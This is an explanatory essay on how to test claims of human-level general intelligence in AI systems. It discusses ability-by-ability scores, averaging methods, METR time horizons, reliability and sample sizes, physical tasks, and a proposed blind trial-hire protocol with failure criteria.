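| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

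The largest gap is in storing long-term memories, where both models scored zero. The tasks include recalling the name of a person the system met the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that its user explained earlier in the week.

Nobody appears to have published a total for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 with a good scaffold would score higher, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

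### How an average hides a zero

A system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth scores 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, with memory storage as the missing ability, and say such a system would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Khoja's threshold of 95% is safer, because a system can reach it only by getting at least half marks on every ability.

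Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averages that punish weak spots more heavily:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. If a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, its ordinary average (p = 1) is 50. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is 30. At p = −1 the result is 18, and as p falls further the result approaches 10, the lower of the two scores.

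Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, based on an earlier version of the scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%. The 24% is less exact than it looks because it depends on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%, although no test could distinguish a memory score of one millionth from one of 1%. Requiring a minimum score for each ability would be simpler and would not depend on the replacement value.

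The weights are also debatable, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. Within the ten abilities, planning and drawing circles quickly with a mouse each count for 1% of the total, though an employer would value planning more.

### Do human tests work on machines?

We can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated. Psychologists have tested thousands of people and found that someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards will probably also cope with other tasks that need working memory, but they have no such evidence for machines.

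*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the whole approach because standard procedures make a test repeatable but don't prove that it measures the same ability in a language model as in a person. *Position* (2025) goes further and calls it an error to treat an AI's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait, since the scoring of such tests was developed for a particular human population.

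Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general intelligence specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can reword a question or switch to a better test. They also cite research in which AI systems' abilities rose together with the computing power used to train them. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. When a system's abilities are this uneven, an examiner can't assume that success on one task predicts success on another, and has to test many more tasks directly.

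Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders who choose their own questions to arrive at different totals, so a company that graded its own model could choose the most lenient interpretation of every task.

### Depth and breadth

A single total also can't show whether a system is fairly good at everything or superb at half of it. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, grade the two separately. Depth is how well a system does a task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. These were their examples in 2023:

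| Level | Compared with people | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

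"Skilled adults" means people who already have the skill being tested, so a test of translating Portuguese would include only people who can read it. This is a much better standard for paid work than the general sample in DeepMind's later framework.

Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work, at the virtuoso level. They place Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence at the competent level, although his million-dollar test is far beyond what a typical skilled entrepreneur could do.

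The scheme doesn't list the tasks, and it requires a given level of performance on only "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the eventual threshold to be very high but below 100%, since individual people can't do everything either. Until somebody sets the list and the threshold, two people can put the same system on different levels. Todd reports that even the 2025 update of the paper rated the best systems as "emerging". He thinks skilled people are the right comparison because employers don't hire people at random.

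### Learning and remembering over weeks

The memory questions in *A Definition of AGI* are a good basis for a test, but most of them cover only a day or a week. A harder test would teach the system a new procedure, give it other work for a month, and then, without a reminder, present a case where the procedure applies. An examiner who also tested the system on the first day could tell whether a later failure meant it had forgotten the procedure or never learned it.

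Researchers disagree about whether a notes file counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues object to models that rely on a very long record of recent text, because this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. They call it a "contortion" that hides the lack of memory. Burnell and colleagues care only about how well a system keeps track of information, however it does so, and would test the system together with its built-in tools.

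Burnell and colleagues have the better rule for judging a claim about what a system can do. A system can use notes, as people use diaries, but they work only if it writes down the right things and looks them up at the right time. A test lasting an afternoon won't show whether it does. In August 2026, the AI shop manager Luna forgot a lateness policy that it had written itself.

### Very long tasks

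The best-known measure of long tasks is the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5's was 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, which predates a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In May, METR could say only that the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

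METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, a tester needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Suppose a set contains only five tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model has a 70% chance of completing each. It will complete all five about 17% of the time, and the results will then show no upper limit. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive because they require paying skilled people for weeks of work.

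A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't show that an AI could do two days of a job, because those tasks have a clear goal and can be scored automatically. Todd's example of a longer job is organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which might need only ten hours of work, but spread over six weeks and involving other people who are late or change their minds. In early 2026, he thought AI was worse than almost all humans at anything that took more than a couple of days to finish. Newer models may have improved on that, but METR's measure can't show by how much.

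### Reliability

Most employees who completed only half their tasks would be dismissed. METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is a more useful standard for an employer but still a low one. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each day's work right has only a 12% chance of getting 20 working days in a row right. People make mistakes too, so a fair test has to count the same kinds of mistakes for people and AI systems, and only those that they don't notice and correct.

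A system with an average success rate of 90% might fail the same tenth of its tasks every time, in which case a manager could give those tasks to somebody else. Or it might fail each task one time in ten, and then somebody would have to check all its work. Running each task ten times would distinguish the two cases, but running each task only once can't.

Detecting rare catastrophic losses requires a larger test. About one in 55 of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables was a catastrophic loss, so an examiner who checked only 50 would have a 40% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the examiner would need to check about 300 deliverables and find no catastrophic losses. No test covered so far has reported the rate of catastrophic losses for both a 2026 model and professionals doing the same work.

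### Physical work

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A robot that makes coffee in the kitchen where its developers trained it hasn't passed, because most of the test is finding the cups and working out how to use the coffee maker. Gary Marcus has a harder version, in which the machine must work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

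Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or a robot in their "generation" category. Any of these positions is reasonable, but anyone claiming human-level general intelligence has to state which one they take. A system that failed the coffee test could still match people at mental work, but it could not pass Nilsson's employment test, which includes jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper.

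### Conditions for a credible test

The developer should hand over the finished system before anybody writes the tasks. Private questions help, but they leak, and a company can train on similar ones without seeing the originals. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. The developer also has to freeze the scaffold at the same time as the model, so that nobody can pick the better score afterwards. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the scaffold.

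The human comparison group has to do the same tasks in the same months, for enough pay to motivate them to do the tasks well. Otherwise the result could be disputed, as ForecastBench's frozen human baseline has been. Deciding whether the people may use AI is harder. Morris and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver whose car has modern safety features, since that is the driver it would replace. By the same reasoning, an AI translator should be compared with a translator who uses AI. But if the claim is that the machine's own abilities match a person's, the people should work without AI. A test could answer both questions by including one group that uses AI and one that doesn't.

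Each test needs limits on cost and human help, announced in advance. A sensible limit on cost is what a person would be paid for the same work. The examiner should log all human help and count the helper's time as part of the AI's cost.

The developer should also register every attempt beforehand and publish the failures, so that nobody has to judge the system by selected successes like OpenAI's ten mathematical results. Finally, the examiner's income should not depend on the result, which rules out a developer testing its own model, as OpenAI did with GDPval.

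### A blind trial hire

One protocol could combine these tests. It would start with tests of DeepMind's ten faculties, because they need the fewest resources and would eliminate a system with an obvious gap. The system would then work on new freelance projects and forecast new questions, and its results would be compared with those of current professionals. If it passed, it would be tested in a job.

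*Beyond the Turing Test* proposed testing AI with a trial project that would take a skilled person days or longer and require knowledge that people gain only after some time in the job. The essay argues that interviews don't work for AI because they consist of short questions that need little background, which language models are good at answering. It found no way to design a trial project for jobs that involve a lot of contact with colleagues or customers. Real employment avoids this problem because the AI would work with actual colleagues and customers.

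Suppose an agency fills 400 remote posts in 20 occupations for four months, half with people and half with copies of the AI system. The employers agree to take part but don't know which kind of worker they have. All contact is in writing. The agency handles contracts and pay for both groups, and it delays the AI's messages and finished work so that its speed doesn't reveal that it is an AI. In the first week, each manager explains a rule that won't matter until the fourth month. Halfway through, each employer changes a procedure that the worker has already learned. At the end, each manager decides whether they would keep the worker, and then guesses whether it was an AI. If most of them guess correctly, the trial wasn't blind, and outside experts should judge the work again without knowing who did it.

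At $6,000 a month each, the 200 people would cost $4.8 million, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. If managers wanted to keep 80% of both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be larger because, unlike the 200 people, the 200 copies of one system may all make the same mistake.

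The claim would fail if any of these things happened:

- The system fell below the agreed human level on any of the ten faculties, however high its average.
- The results showed that managers would keep the AI less often than the people by more than 10 percentage points, a margin set before the trial.
- In any one occupation, managers would keep most of the people and almost none of the AI workers.
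- The AI made serious uncorrected mistakes clearly more often than the people did.
- It needed more human help than a new employee normally gets.

A system that passed all these tests but cost more than a worker's wage would still support a claim about intelligence, though not one about replacing workers. The trial could also be inconclusive. If managers would keep 80% of the people and 75% of the AI workers, the interval for the difference would run from about 13 points in the people's favour to 3 points in the AI's. The developer would then have to pay for a larger trial before claiming human-level general intelligence.
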